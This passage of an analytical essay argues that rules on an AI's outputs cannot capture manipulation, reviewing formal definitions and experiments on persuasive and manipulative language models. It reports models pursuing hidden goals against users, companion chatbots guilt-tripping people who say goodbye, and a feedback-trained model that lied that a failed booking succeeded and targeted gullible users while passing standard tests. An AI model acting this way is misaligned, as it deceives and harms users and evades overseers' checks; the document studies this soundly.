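Let M(m, s) be 1 if message m is manipulative in setting s, and 0 if it isn't. An output rule is a function R(m) of the message alone. R can match M everywhere only if M never varies with s for a given m, so a single message that is manipulative in one setting but not in another rules out a match. Banning more phrases or using a more capable model to apply the rule wouldn't help, because the message doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases.

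How much this matters in practice depends on how often each setting occurs. If a message is manipulative in a fifth of its uses, the most accurate output rule will pass it and be wrong a fifth of the time. If it is manipulative in half of them, the rule will be wrong half the time whether it passes or blocks the message. A developer might therefore tolerate a few unusual pairs of cases from philosophy papers, but would have a serious problem if common messages were also manipulative in some settings and not in others.

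### Where the pairs come from

The same words can be manipulative or benign depending on context. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which can be a guilt trip or a benign remark. According to the paper, particular words probably have no inherent connection with manipulativeness. A text classifier for manipulation would therefore have to account for many contextual factors that are hard to identify.

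On means-based accounts, whether a statement is manipulative often depends on its target. When the doctor in Futile Treatment says that 10 per cent of patients don't survive, he exploits Ms. Jackson's susceptibility to framing. The same sentence wouldn't be manipulative as a reply to a statistician who had asked for the death rate. Carroll and colleagues mention someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. A lecturer could give the same list to students of aviation safety without manipulating them.

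On influencer-based accounts, whether a statement is manipulative can depend entirely on the speaker. In Trust Me, you give your friend a sound argument to prepare her for a later lie, but someone with no such plan could give her the same argument in the same words. If Gorin is right, only the person planning to lie is manipulating her.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". Though it sounds as if it were about process alone, this definition can depend on both the influencer's intent and the effect on the target's capacity to reason. Two identical messages could therefore differ in whether they are manipulative, because of a difference in either one. This may be why Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulative cues in a message only as a proxy for process harm.

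Effect-based accounts even more readily allow the same message to be manipulative in one case and not in another, because the same advice can turn out well for one person and badly for another. Only accounts that define manipulation by a message's content avoid this. If manipulating someone were just telling her something false, we could check each message against the facts without knowing anything about the speaker or the listener. But that definition would wrongly include a friend who misremembers a train time, and it would miss manipulation that involves no false statement, such as a teenager nagging for a phone.

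### Adding the conversation, the user and the selection

The natural response is to let the rule depend on more than the message. If the judge can read the rest of the conversation, many cases like "you promised to give it to me!" can be settled. The judge can also see patterns that no single message contains, such as Irving's steering every conversation back to loneliness. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in longer conversations, has judgement rules for fifteen strategies, some of which make sense only if the judge can read the earlier turns. "Fact denial", for example, means bluntly denying the user's stated views, memories or experiences. "Doubling down" means refusing to acknowledge a weakness after the user has pointed it out. For doubling down, the judge must also find a plan not to compromise in the model's private reasoning, so this rule already depends on more than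 what the user receives.

A conversation also lets the user ask questions. Evans and colleagues suggest "truthfulness amplification", which means asking a truthful system whether you would change your mind if you researched the topic for a day, or whether independent auditors would judge that it had been misleading you. This could help Breakey's Bob, who doesn't know that Anna is leaving anything out, if he thinks to ask. It would do little about a guilt trip, because the user may still feel guilty after the system has answered every question truthfully.

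Facts about the user separate Ms. Jackson from the statistician. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) identifies emotional manipulation by its hiddenness and its exploitation of vulnerabilities, and distinguishes methods that work on emotions, social norms and attention. To tell whether a message exploits a vulnerability, we need to know what the user is vulnerable to, and the same knowledge is useful for manipulating the user. Carroll and colleagues report the legal scholar Ryan Calo's worry that collecting detailed data on individuals makes them more vulnerable to tailored manipulation. The developer also has to study the people who receive the messages, which the original reasoning was supposed to make unnecessary.

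Even this isn't enough for Trust Me. You and the honest adviser could be talking to the same friend and have said all the same things to her so far. To tell you apart, we would have to know how each of you chose what to say.

*Truthful AI* defines lying in a way that suggests how we might define manipulation by a machine. Evans and colleagues call a false statement by an AI system a lie if strong selection for the speaker's benefit produced it, with little or no selection for truth. A footnote makes this more precise by imagining many nearby situations in which the facts and the speaker's possible gains vary. In a lie, what the speaker says across these situations depends heavily on what would benefit the speaker and hardly at all on the facts. The definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs. Without the condition that the statement is false, it is close to Gorin's idea of influence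 that fails to track reasons.

Researchers with access to a model can look for a related kind of indifference inside it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares the probability a model internally assigns to a statement with whether the model asserts it. If the two are barely correlated, the model is making claims without regard to what it believes. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed wouldn't be indifferent in this way, because its claims would depend closely on its beliefs. This measure wouldn't flag you in Trust Me, because you believe everything you tell your friend before the planned lie.

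A counterfactual test has to compare several runs of a system, so we can't apply it to a single output. Computer scientists call a requirement that relates several runs a hyperproperty. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) studies mechanisms that correct a system's output when it violates such a requirement. The paper shows that enforcement is in general undecidable when runs arrive one after another with no limit on their number, which means that no algorithm can handle every requirement of this kind. It also gives algorithms for simpler cases. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) describes monitors that construct extra runs to compare. Neither paper is about manipulation, but a developer could borrow the idea to ask what a shopping assistant would have recommended if the shop earned nothing from the sale.

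With all this information, a rule could be both sound and complete, because it could classify identical messages differently. But we would have to write out the definition of manipulation and check everything it mentions, so the rule would no longer be an output rule.

### Formal definitions of AI manipulation

A developer could change what a system gains by influencing people, rather than check how it selected each message. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world's state delicate if it is hard to specify the right goal for it and easy to damage it on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They aim to train a system that has no incentive to change the delicate state, so that nobody has to specify which beliefs people should have.

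A causal diagram can show whether a system could have an incentive to control a user's beliefs. Arrows run from the system's action to the things it affects, and from those to its reward. In a diagram with a single decision, the system can have this incentive only if a path of arrows leads from its action through the user's beliefs to its reward. A path-specific objective removes the incentive by scoring each action as if the beliefs had developed as they would have under a default action. If a is the action, ā the default, Z the delicate state (here, the user's beliefs) and U the reward, an ordinary system maximises U(a, Z(a)), while one with a path-specific objective maximises U(a, Z(ā)).

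In the simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1, and the short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short route as if the person were still there, which makes it worth zero, so the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short route. It still responds to changes in the delicate state, here the person's position, but has no incentive to cause them.

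Removing the incentive isn't always enough. Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender system whose users came to like whatever it showed them. The users' preferences still drifted, though less than under ordinary training, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others pull them in different directions.

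This is closest to an influencer-based standard, because it concerns what the system has reason to bring about. A means-based theorist could still find that a system trained this way accidentally subverts someone's reasoning. The method can also rule out good influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system for choosing the order of maths exercises would be useless if it didn't try to change what students believe.

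In 2023, Carroll and colleagues used the same kind of diagram to explain incentives, one of their four components of manipulation. They didn't combine the four components into a single definition, because each raises a problem.

- An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it. Nor is it necessary, since an untrained system could produce a manipulative message by chance.
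- Intent would exclude such accidents. On one proposal, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and if none of them was better by the system's own model of the world and its own goals. But for a language model that information is hard to get at.
- Covertness is hard to measure, because asking people whether they noticed an influence may lead them to say yes. It is also unclear what they must be unaware of, which could be the training, the way the system makes decisions, or the fact that a system is involved at all.
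- Harm requires a baseline and a judgement about which changes in people are good.

A developer cannot determine any of these from a message alone. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* quotes a definition that uses only the first three. Under that definition, a system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Leaving out harm avoids some of the value judgements, but a developer would still need evidence about the system and about what users understand.

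*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that limits how far ahead a system learns to plan. The reward combines the immediate result of an action with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. What actually happens later doesn't add to the reward, so training doesn't reinforce a long scheme whose steps seem pointless to the overseer. This method would be unlikely to teach a system to spend two months building trust for a lie. It could still teach the system to use a flattering message that works immediately, though the paper describes such single-step problems as easier to deal with.

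These methods haven't produced an agreed definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats it as an open question how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence.

### Two defences of a full specification

One way to defend a full specification is to let the rule define the wrong. In chess, an illegal move is just a move that breaks the rules. A developer could likewise stipulate that a manipulative output is just one that breaks the rule. Researchers do something a little like this when they need to measure manipulation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), for instance, treats manipulation as a property of outputs and makes no claims about what models intend or believe.

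The stipulation makes the rule sound and complete, but only for a new concept. A speed limit defines speeding in the same way, yet someone can drive dangerously in fog while staying well below it. If the developer removed the ban on invented deadlines, they would no longer break the rule, but nobody would think they had stopped being manipulative. The developer couldn't even say the new rule was worse at preventing manipulation, since by stipulation both rules would prevent it perfectly.

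The comparison with games works better when both sides have accepted the rules. A poker player can't complain that an opponent bluffed. But people who ask a chatbot about their health haven't agreed that whatever its developer permits is fair, and most will never have seen the rule.

A better defence keeps the ordinary meaning of "manipulation" and restricts the system. A machine at a railway station might answer only one question, about the next train to a given destination, and always give the first departure in the timetable. A rule that requires exactly this answer is plausibly both sound and complete for this machine. Someone else could use the same sentence to manipulate a traveller, but the machine does not select its answers for that purpose. Its owner could still manipulate travellers, for instance by leaving a rival company's trains out of the timetable.

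The guarantee weakens once the system can choose how to present the permitted statements. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave language models six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary. The instructions were either neutral or gave the model a role in an institution with an aim, such as getting more people to sign up for a financial product. The facts and their order were the same in both versions. The study covered 160 such scenarios and 12 models or model settings.

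On average, the models included more than 98 per cent of both the favourable and the adverse facts under either set of instructions. But when they had an institutional aim, they put favourable facts before adverse ones about 11 percentage points more often on average. Their wording also favoured the aim more, by 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, as scored by another language model. For example, describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it sound small. Most models showed almost no such distortion in legal scenarios.

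A rule that only required all six facts would have passed nearly all of these summaries. This shows that an institution's aim can affect a message without changing which facts it contains. It doesn't show that the summaries were manipulative, and Giannouris and colleagues don't count persuasion as a failure in itself.

Restricting a system to true statements leaves even more room for manipulation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue for it. Their belief in the theory rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate study, the researchers also told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by less than 5 points. Part of the difference came from conversations in which the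 model did not argue for the theory, which lowered belief by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had nearly two-thirds of its usual effect.

The instruction didn't work as a perfectly enforced rule would, since about 6 per cent of the model's relevant claims were still false. But even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief rose by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues think the model emphasised suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion. Checking an argument claim by claim tests only local truth. The instruction was clearly worth giving, but it didn't prevent the model from misleading people.

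The developer could tighten the rule again by fixing the order and wording of the facts, as a standard food label does. That would make the system much more like the station machine. The guarantee would then hold because the system had almost nothing left to choose, and it would disappear if the developer let the system answer follow-up questions in its own words.

If you aren't manipulating your friend with sound arguments, and Candidate Green isn't manipulating her voters, as someone who rejects Gorin's cases would say, a rule may not need to take account of such hidden plans. But this critic would also have to explain the doctor's 10 per cent figure, either by denying that the doctor manipulates Ms. Jackson or by saying that anyone who gives the statistician the same figure is manipulating him. The second claim is absurd. The first is more reasonable, since the figure is true and she could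 have worked out the survival rate from it. Even so, "you promised to give it to me!" would be a guilt trip on some occasions and not on others. Rejecting Gorin's cases therefore makes it less important to know how a system selected its messages, but the rule would still have to depend on the conversation and the user.

### Rules and outcomes as proxies

A rule can still be useful without being a full specification, and Evans and colleagues make a good case for one. Enforcing a standard against damaging falsehoods would require tracing a statement's consequences far beyond the conversation, and could easily miss people who were hurt only indirectly or never realised they had been deceived. Evans and colleagues therefore prefer standards based on what a system said.

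*Truthful AI* argues that AI systems should ideally be "broadly truthful", which includes not using true statements to mislead people, but that this standard is too vague to enforce. It therefore proposes a narrower standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as such. The narrower standard is in effect a proxy for broad truthfulness. The argument resembles Sunstein's case for a norm against manipulation, since a rule that sometimes gives the wrong answer may still do more good than judging each case afresh. Output rules about manipulation are similarly attractive because an outsider can check whether a system follows them.

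A developer might instead guarantee outcomes, for example by promising that no user will end up worse off or make a choice she would reject on good reflection. On means-based and influencer-based accounts, this is also only a proxy for non-manipulation. The guarantee holds when a dealer manipulates a buyer by lying to sell her a car that suits her, and it can fail without any manipulation when a patient has a rare reaction after honest medical advice.

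Output rules and outcome guarantees miss different things, so a developer has a reason to use both. Inventing a rival buyer breaks a rule against false claims even if the customer loves the car. Measuring outcomes could reveal that a series of true, permitted messages is leading people into bad decisions. A message can still pass both tests and be manipulative, as in Trust Me.

### When a system picks the most effective message

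A proxy can also look better in testing than it is in use. In an invented example, a system has 1,000 candidate outputs, 100 of them manipulative. The rule blocks 80 of those and 90 of the 900 innocent ones.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulative** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Innocent** | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The rule is neither sound nor complete, but it seems fairly good. Only 20 of the 830 outputs that pass (2.4 per cent) are manipulative. If the system picks each message at random from the outputs that pass, the same share of its messages will be manipulative.

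But suppose the system draws ten passing candidates and sends the one most likely to work, and that manipulative candidates are always more likely to work than innocent ones. The system then sends an innocent message only if all ten are innocent. The chance of that is (810/830)¹⁰, or about 78 per cent, so about 22 per cent of the messages it sends are manipulative. With a hundred draws, about 91 per cent would be manipulative.

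The calculation assumes that the draws are independent, so each has a 2.4 per cent chance of being manipulative whatever the others are. In practice, the candidates for one user might resemble each other. If the ten were always either all manipulative or all innocent, selection would make no difference and the figure would stay at 2.4 per cent. The calculation also assumes that manipulative messages always win, which matters just as much. If they worked no better than innocent ones, the figure would also be 2.4 per cent, so a developer needs evidence about what persuades people.

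The rule still helps a lot, because without it about 65 per cent of the messages sent would be manipulative. But a developer who checked a random sample of passing candidates would find a rate of 2.4 per cent and could badly underestimate the rate among the messages users receive. Sampling the messages the system sends would be better. To bring the rate among those down to 2.4 per cent, the rule would have to block 98 of the 100 manipulative candidates instead of 80, while still passing the same 810 innocent ones.

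The starting figure of 100 in 1,000 isn't fixed either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* tested leading language models in 13,590 scenarios, including bargaining, debates, sales and sorting an inbox, and concluded that the models have no stable tendency to manipulate. When the task encouraged a model to misrepresent what it would do, the rewards for manipulating and the user's permissiveness mattered most. When the task encouraged distorted claims about the facts, the difficulty of manipulating mattered most. So a developer who measures the rate in sales conversations can't assume it will be the same in a debate.

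## Experiments that measure manipulative wording and its effects separately

Only experiments with people can test the assumption, in the example of the 1,000 outputs, that manipulative messages work better than innocent ones. Such experiments have to measure a system's wording separately from its effects to show whether the two are correlated.

### How the DeepMind study worked

Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulative wording and its effects separately in nine studies, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They ran one study for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three domains (public policy, finance and health), with 10,101 participants in all. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance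 studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they said which of two food supplements they preferred.

About a third of them then talked to the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to favour the risky fund, and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative cues (the "instructed model"). Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal but no instructions to use the cues (the "goal-only model"). The rest read a set of cards instead of talking to an AI. The cards were also one-sided, so someone whose cards favoured the risky fund, for instance, saw three points in its favour and three against the safe one.

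Participants then gave their opinion again. Those who had started out neutral or already leaning the way the model or cards were pushing counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 60 and was pushed toward 100 had to reach 80. Those who had leaned the other way counted as having switched sides if they crossed the midpoint.

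Participants also had two chances to act. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra bonus on the investments they had chosen. In health, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

These changes in belief and behaviour are only a loose proxy for outcome harm. They include people convinced by sound arguments, and a move into the safe fund counts the same as a move into the risky one. The researchers also invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, so nobody could come to real harm. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible.

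### Counting the cues

For process harm, the researchers counted the responses that contained at least one of eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency or scarcity, attempts to make people doubt those around them (including institutions such as the news media), and attempts to make people doubt their own perception and memory.

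Some of these are hard to identify from the wording alone. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates a real danger or makes one up, so whoever applies the definition has to know how dangerous the thing is. A promise is false only if the speaker can't ensure that it comes true.

Another language model judged which responses contained a cue. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, it was right about 95 per cent of the time. On a harder set, made up of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57 per cent of the time. That set left out the obviously innocent responses, so the judge probably does better on an ordinary conversation. But people also disagree about the hard cases. In a small comparison, the experts agreed little with either the judge (0.15) or lay raters (−0.05), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance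 would produce.

Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated the judge only on those. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of the instructed model's responses and in 8.8 per cent of the goal-only model's, so the model sometimes used manipulative wording without being told to. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common cues. In simulated conversations, where a second language model played the participant, the rates rose to 64.5 and 22.3 per cent, which suggests that they depend a lot on how the participant talks.

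### More cues but similar effects

The table gives the percentage of participants who changed their view or acted. The figures for strengthening a view and for switching sides come from different people, because each person could do only one.

| | Instructed model | Goal-only model | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 56 | 55 | 47 |
| Policy: switched sides | 49 | 46 | 31 |
| Policy: signed petition | 40 | 39 | 34 |
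| Policy: donated | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Finance: strengthened view | 49 | 42 | 17 |
| Finance: switched sides | 65 | 62 | 35 |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62 | 60 | 52 |
| Health: strengthened view | 59 | 50 | 58 |
| Health: switched sides | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Health: paid for trial | 11 | 10 | 10 |

In policy and finance, both models usually had more effect than the cards. But the instructed model had a significantly greater effect than the goal-only model on only three of the twelve measures (strengthened views in finance and both kinds of belief change in health). In policy, the instructed model used cues in more than three times as many responses as the goal-only model, but its effect was not significantly greater on any measure.

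The cues clearly didn't transform the model's influence on policy opinions, but they could have increased it a little. Before rounding, the instructed model is ahead on all twelve measures, though often by a point or less. On switching sides over a policy, it leads 49 to 46, and the data are compatible with anything from its doing about 3 points worse to its doing nearly 10 points better.

Both models also used some manipulative wording, so the comparison is between more of it and less. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues occurred independently across five responses, about 37 per cent of people who talked to the goal-only model would have seen at least one, compared with 84 per cent of those who talked to the instructed model.

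We can't attribute the three exceptions to the cues, because nobody counted cues in finance or health. The two models may also have differed in other ways. Akbulut and colleagues mention an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive people only when they describe the goal-only model, so the instructed model may have been freer to make things up. In health, participants rated the goal-only model's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 and the instructed model's at 3.3, and a model that seems less knowledgeable will persuade fewer people whether or not it appeals to guilt.

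In health, the goal-only model was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's views. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and they changed more minds than the cards in other domains. The same conversations would have seemed more effective if compared with less persuasive cards, which is a practical example of the baseline problem. Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

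### Which cues went with a change of mind

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether conversations containing a particular cue ended in more change in belief or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in both, while maligning others and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more change in belief.

These correlations don't show that guilt trips backfire. A model may resort to guilt because someone is already resisting it. Similarly, someone who already distrusts the news may prompt the model to attack it and then agree with the attack. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be due to chance. To measure the effect of guilt trips, they would have to choose at random which conversations contain them.

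### Hidden goals with and without a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to measuring outcome harm, because they decided in advance which choices were bad. Each of their 233 participants played someone with a problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work. Of the four options, one suited the person described and the others were bad in various ways. In the financial scenarios, one bad option was a suspiciously cheap product with hardly any reviews, modelled on online scams, and in the emotional scenarios, one was to blame yourself.

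Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with one of three agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to help them. A second earned points for steering them to a particular bad option. A third had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and urgency.

The hidden goal made people much more likely to switch to a bad option, but adding the list made almost no difference. In the financial scenarios, people switched in 61 per cent of cases with the agent that had only a goal, 60 per cent with the agent that also had the list, and 28 per cent with the neutral agent. (The paper's abstract gives 36 per cent for the neutral agent, which is still much lower.) In the emotional scenarios, the figure was about 42 per cent for both manipulative agents and 13 per cent for the neutral one.

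The agent without the list could have come up with tactics of its own, because it was instructed to think about the participant's personality and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The comparison therefore doesn't show that tactics are useless. The list slightly affected how people rated the options. It increased the shift toward the option the agent was pushing in the financial scenarios and reduced it in the emotional ones. It may also have made the agent's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29 per cent of people who talked to the agent with the list mentioned signs of such a motive without being asked, compared with 13 per cent for the agent without it. A tactic that adds pressure may lose some of its effect when people notice it.

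A rule banning everything on the list would not remove the hidden goal, which was enough to cause most of the harm in this experiment.

### Tactic detectors and belief change

If manipulative wording predicted effects, software that detects it should be able to pick out the conversations that changed people most. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested this with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. The model had a harmful hidden incentive in some conversations, a prosocial one in others, and none in the rest. People's belief in a related statement moved by an average of about 16 points out of 100.

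The researchers then scored every conversation with methods others had developed for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, and compared the scores with the size of the shift. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, none significant. The exception, a rating of how persuasive the model was overall, reached only 0.14.

These correlations could understate the link. They use the size of the shift regardless of direction, so a person who moved away from the model's advice counts the same as one who took it. The labels are also unreliable, which weakens the correlations. Two trained people who labelled the tactics in 98 turns chose the same label only 55 per cent of the time. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a similar problem from October 2026. Two of its authors agreed only moderately about which tactics appeared in 100 replies, and a language model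 that read the text hardly agreed with them.

The transcripts contain some information about effects. *The Hidden Puppet Master* gave four language models the conversation and the person's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Part of this correlation may come from the initial rating, since someone who starts at 95 can't move up much. Even so, a developer who wants to know how a conversation will affect people seems better off asking a model to predict the effect than asking it to look for tactics.

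### Experiments in which the wording mattered

Manipulative wording had a much clearer effect in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many make more money the longer people stay. De Freitas and his co-authors had GPT-4o pose as a user and say goodbye 1,200 times across six popular apps. In 37 per cent of cases the chatbot replied with an emotional tactic, such as a guilt appeal ("You're leaving already?") or a hint that it had more to say. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

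Users stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Some of the extra engagement may therefore be users scolding the chatbot. The tactics also made users more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app.

I suspect the effect is so much larger here because the guilt appeal is nearly the whole message when someone says goodbye to a chatbot, and it succeeds if the person replies once more. In a discussion of farm subsidies, a guilt appeal is one sentence among many arguments, and the person may have held an opinion for years.

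Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, also found that wording matters, and their design addresses the question more directly. They kept the content of a response comparable while adding appeals to authority, emotional urgency, other people's behaviour or the common good, at three levels of intensity. Each of 120 participants completed twelve tasks. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction, neutral wording averaged 0.22 and appeals to authority averaged 0.58. More intense wording had a larger effect.

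This is weak evidence that manipulative wording changes what people decide. Because the score includes emotional reactions, an emotional message can raise it without changing anyone's decision. Asif and colleagues also generated the manipulative versions by searching for wording with high expected persuasive strength, so we would expect those versions to be more persuasive. And they give the correlation between intensity and effect as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another.

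### Persuasion by facts

Much of what makes AI persuasive seems to be factual content, which isn't on any list of manipulative cues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers randomly varied the models' instructions on how to persuade. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, while those told to appeal to the person's moral values moved it by less than 8.3. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues (2025) likewise found AI agents persuading voters in the US, Canada and Poland with relevant facts and evidence. So a system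 can have large effects by means that look entirely rational but are sometimes less rational than they look, since the methods that made Hackenburg's models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A rule against guilt trips and false urgency wouldn't catch a false statistic, and measuring the change in opinion wouldn't show whether the statistic was true.

### The same agent with a warning

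The reverse test keeps the influencer the same and changes what the target knows. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 people asked for advice from an agent with a harmful hidden objective. After the agent's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that contained a manipulative tactic, and people could click to see the manipulative phrase and a possible incentive behind it. Beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the agent's objective without the labels and 3.3 points with them.

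Some of this may be plain distrust, since no group talked to an honest agent under the same warnings. But it shows how much the effect of an agent's tactics can depend on something outside its messages.

Definitions of manipulation differ on whether the agent was still manipulating the people who saw the labels. On Noggle's 1996 definition it was, if we credit it with aims at all, because it was still trying to lead them astray. If manipulation has to be hidden, the agent may have stopped manipulating them. If manipulation is defined by distorted choices, it manipulated fewer of them. The results don't show which definition is right, because they are consistent with all three.

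### What a weak link would refute

The policy results and the detectors' failure do count against using cues to predict effects. A developer who halved a system's guilt appeals couldn't assume that it would then lead half as many people into bad decisions.

Finding that manipulative wording works no better than honest wording doesn't refute the view that the means alone make an influence manipulative. If an experiment found that lies change no more minds than true statements do, we would still call them lies. Similarly, a means-based theorist can call a guilt trip manipulative even if it fails. The finding would be a problem for her only if she also claimed that manipulative means usually work better than honest ones.

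The results also don't show how well cues track manipulative means. On several of the accounts above, the goal-only model was manipulating people even when it used no cues. It hid its goal and argued for its assigned side, and it would have argued just as readily for the other side if the researchers had assigned that instead. Klenk would probably see this as indifference to people's reasons, and a theorist of hidden influence would point to the concealed goal. If they are right, Akbulut and colleagues were comparing two manipulative models, so the similar effects are unsurprising. A more informative comparison would add a model that argues for the same conclusion but tells people at the start which side it is on.

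None of these experiments directly measured whether people's reasoning had gone wrong. One way to get closer would be to tell people how a system had influenced them and ask whether they still held the belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* did part of this. At the end, all participants learned what the agent's hidden incentive had been, and they then rated its advice lower than they had a few minutes earlier, including those who had seen no labels. But they answered questions only about the advice, the agent and AI assistants in general, and didn't rate the belief again, so we don't know how many would have gone back to what they thought before the conversation.

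## Systems trained for results while told to follow output rules

In most of those experiments, researchers told a model what to do and measured how people reacted. Developers can also train a model on the reactions, so that whatever worked with one person becomes more likely with the next. This makes the earlier selection problem worse because training changes the pool of messages, which stays fixed when a system only picks the most effective of ten permitted ones. If a rule misses some manipulative messages and they work well, the trained system will produce more of them. Through selection alone, Hackenburg and colleagues made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive to real people. At each turn, they generated at least twelve replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would change opinions most.

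A system can manipulate people either by breaking a rule or while obeying it. If it breaks a ban on false claims, the ban may still describe perfectly what the system should have done, and the developer's problem is enforcement. Only manipulation that the rule permits shows that the rule is incomplete. Studies of training have mostly found systems breaking the rules they were given.

### Training on approval

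Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, to win approval from simulated users. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

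Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful ways of pleasing users. It encouraged people who wanted to drink, gamble or steal. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When its ticket-booking tool failed, which users couldn't see, it told them that the booking had succeeded. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the replies by checking for behaviours specific to each kind of conversation, such as lying about a booking, rather than by applying a general definition of manipulation.

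The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy-style conversations susceptible, meaning that they rated replies highly for encouraging their harmful wishes. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. This was easier because notes about each user described the susceptible ones as gullible or easily convinced. In another version, half the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in favourite colour, yet the model still learned to encourage people who liked red and not people who liked blue. A developer who checked a random sample of replies could easily miss such targeting. With 2 per cent of users susceptible, training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear.

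When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. If we take that reasoning at face value, the model is in the same position as Mike, who sincerely thought his daughter should feel guilty, and on Noggle's 1996 account it might not be manipulating anyone. But a model's written reasoning may not show why it gave a reply. Klenk's idea of indifference fits better, because the training kept whatever raised ratings.

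### Filtering the training data

Williams and colleagues were surprised by how hard this was to prevent. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. In the therapy-style conversations, this did little to reduce harmful replies, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

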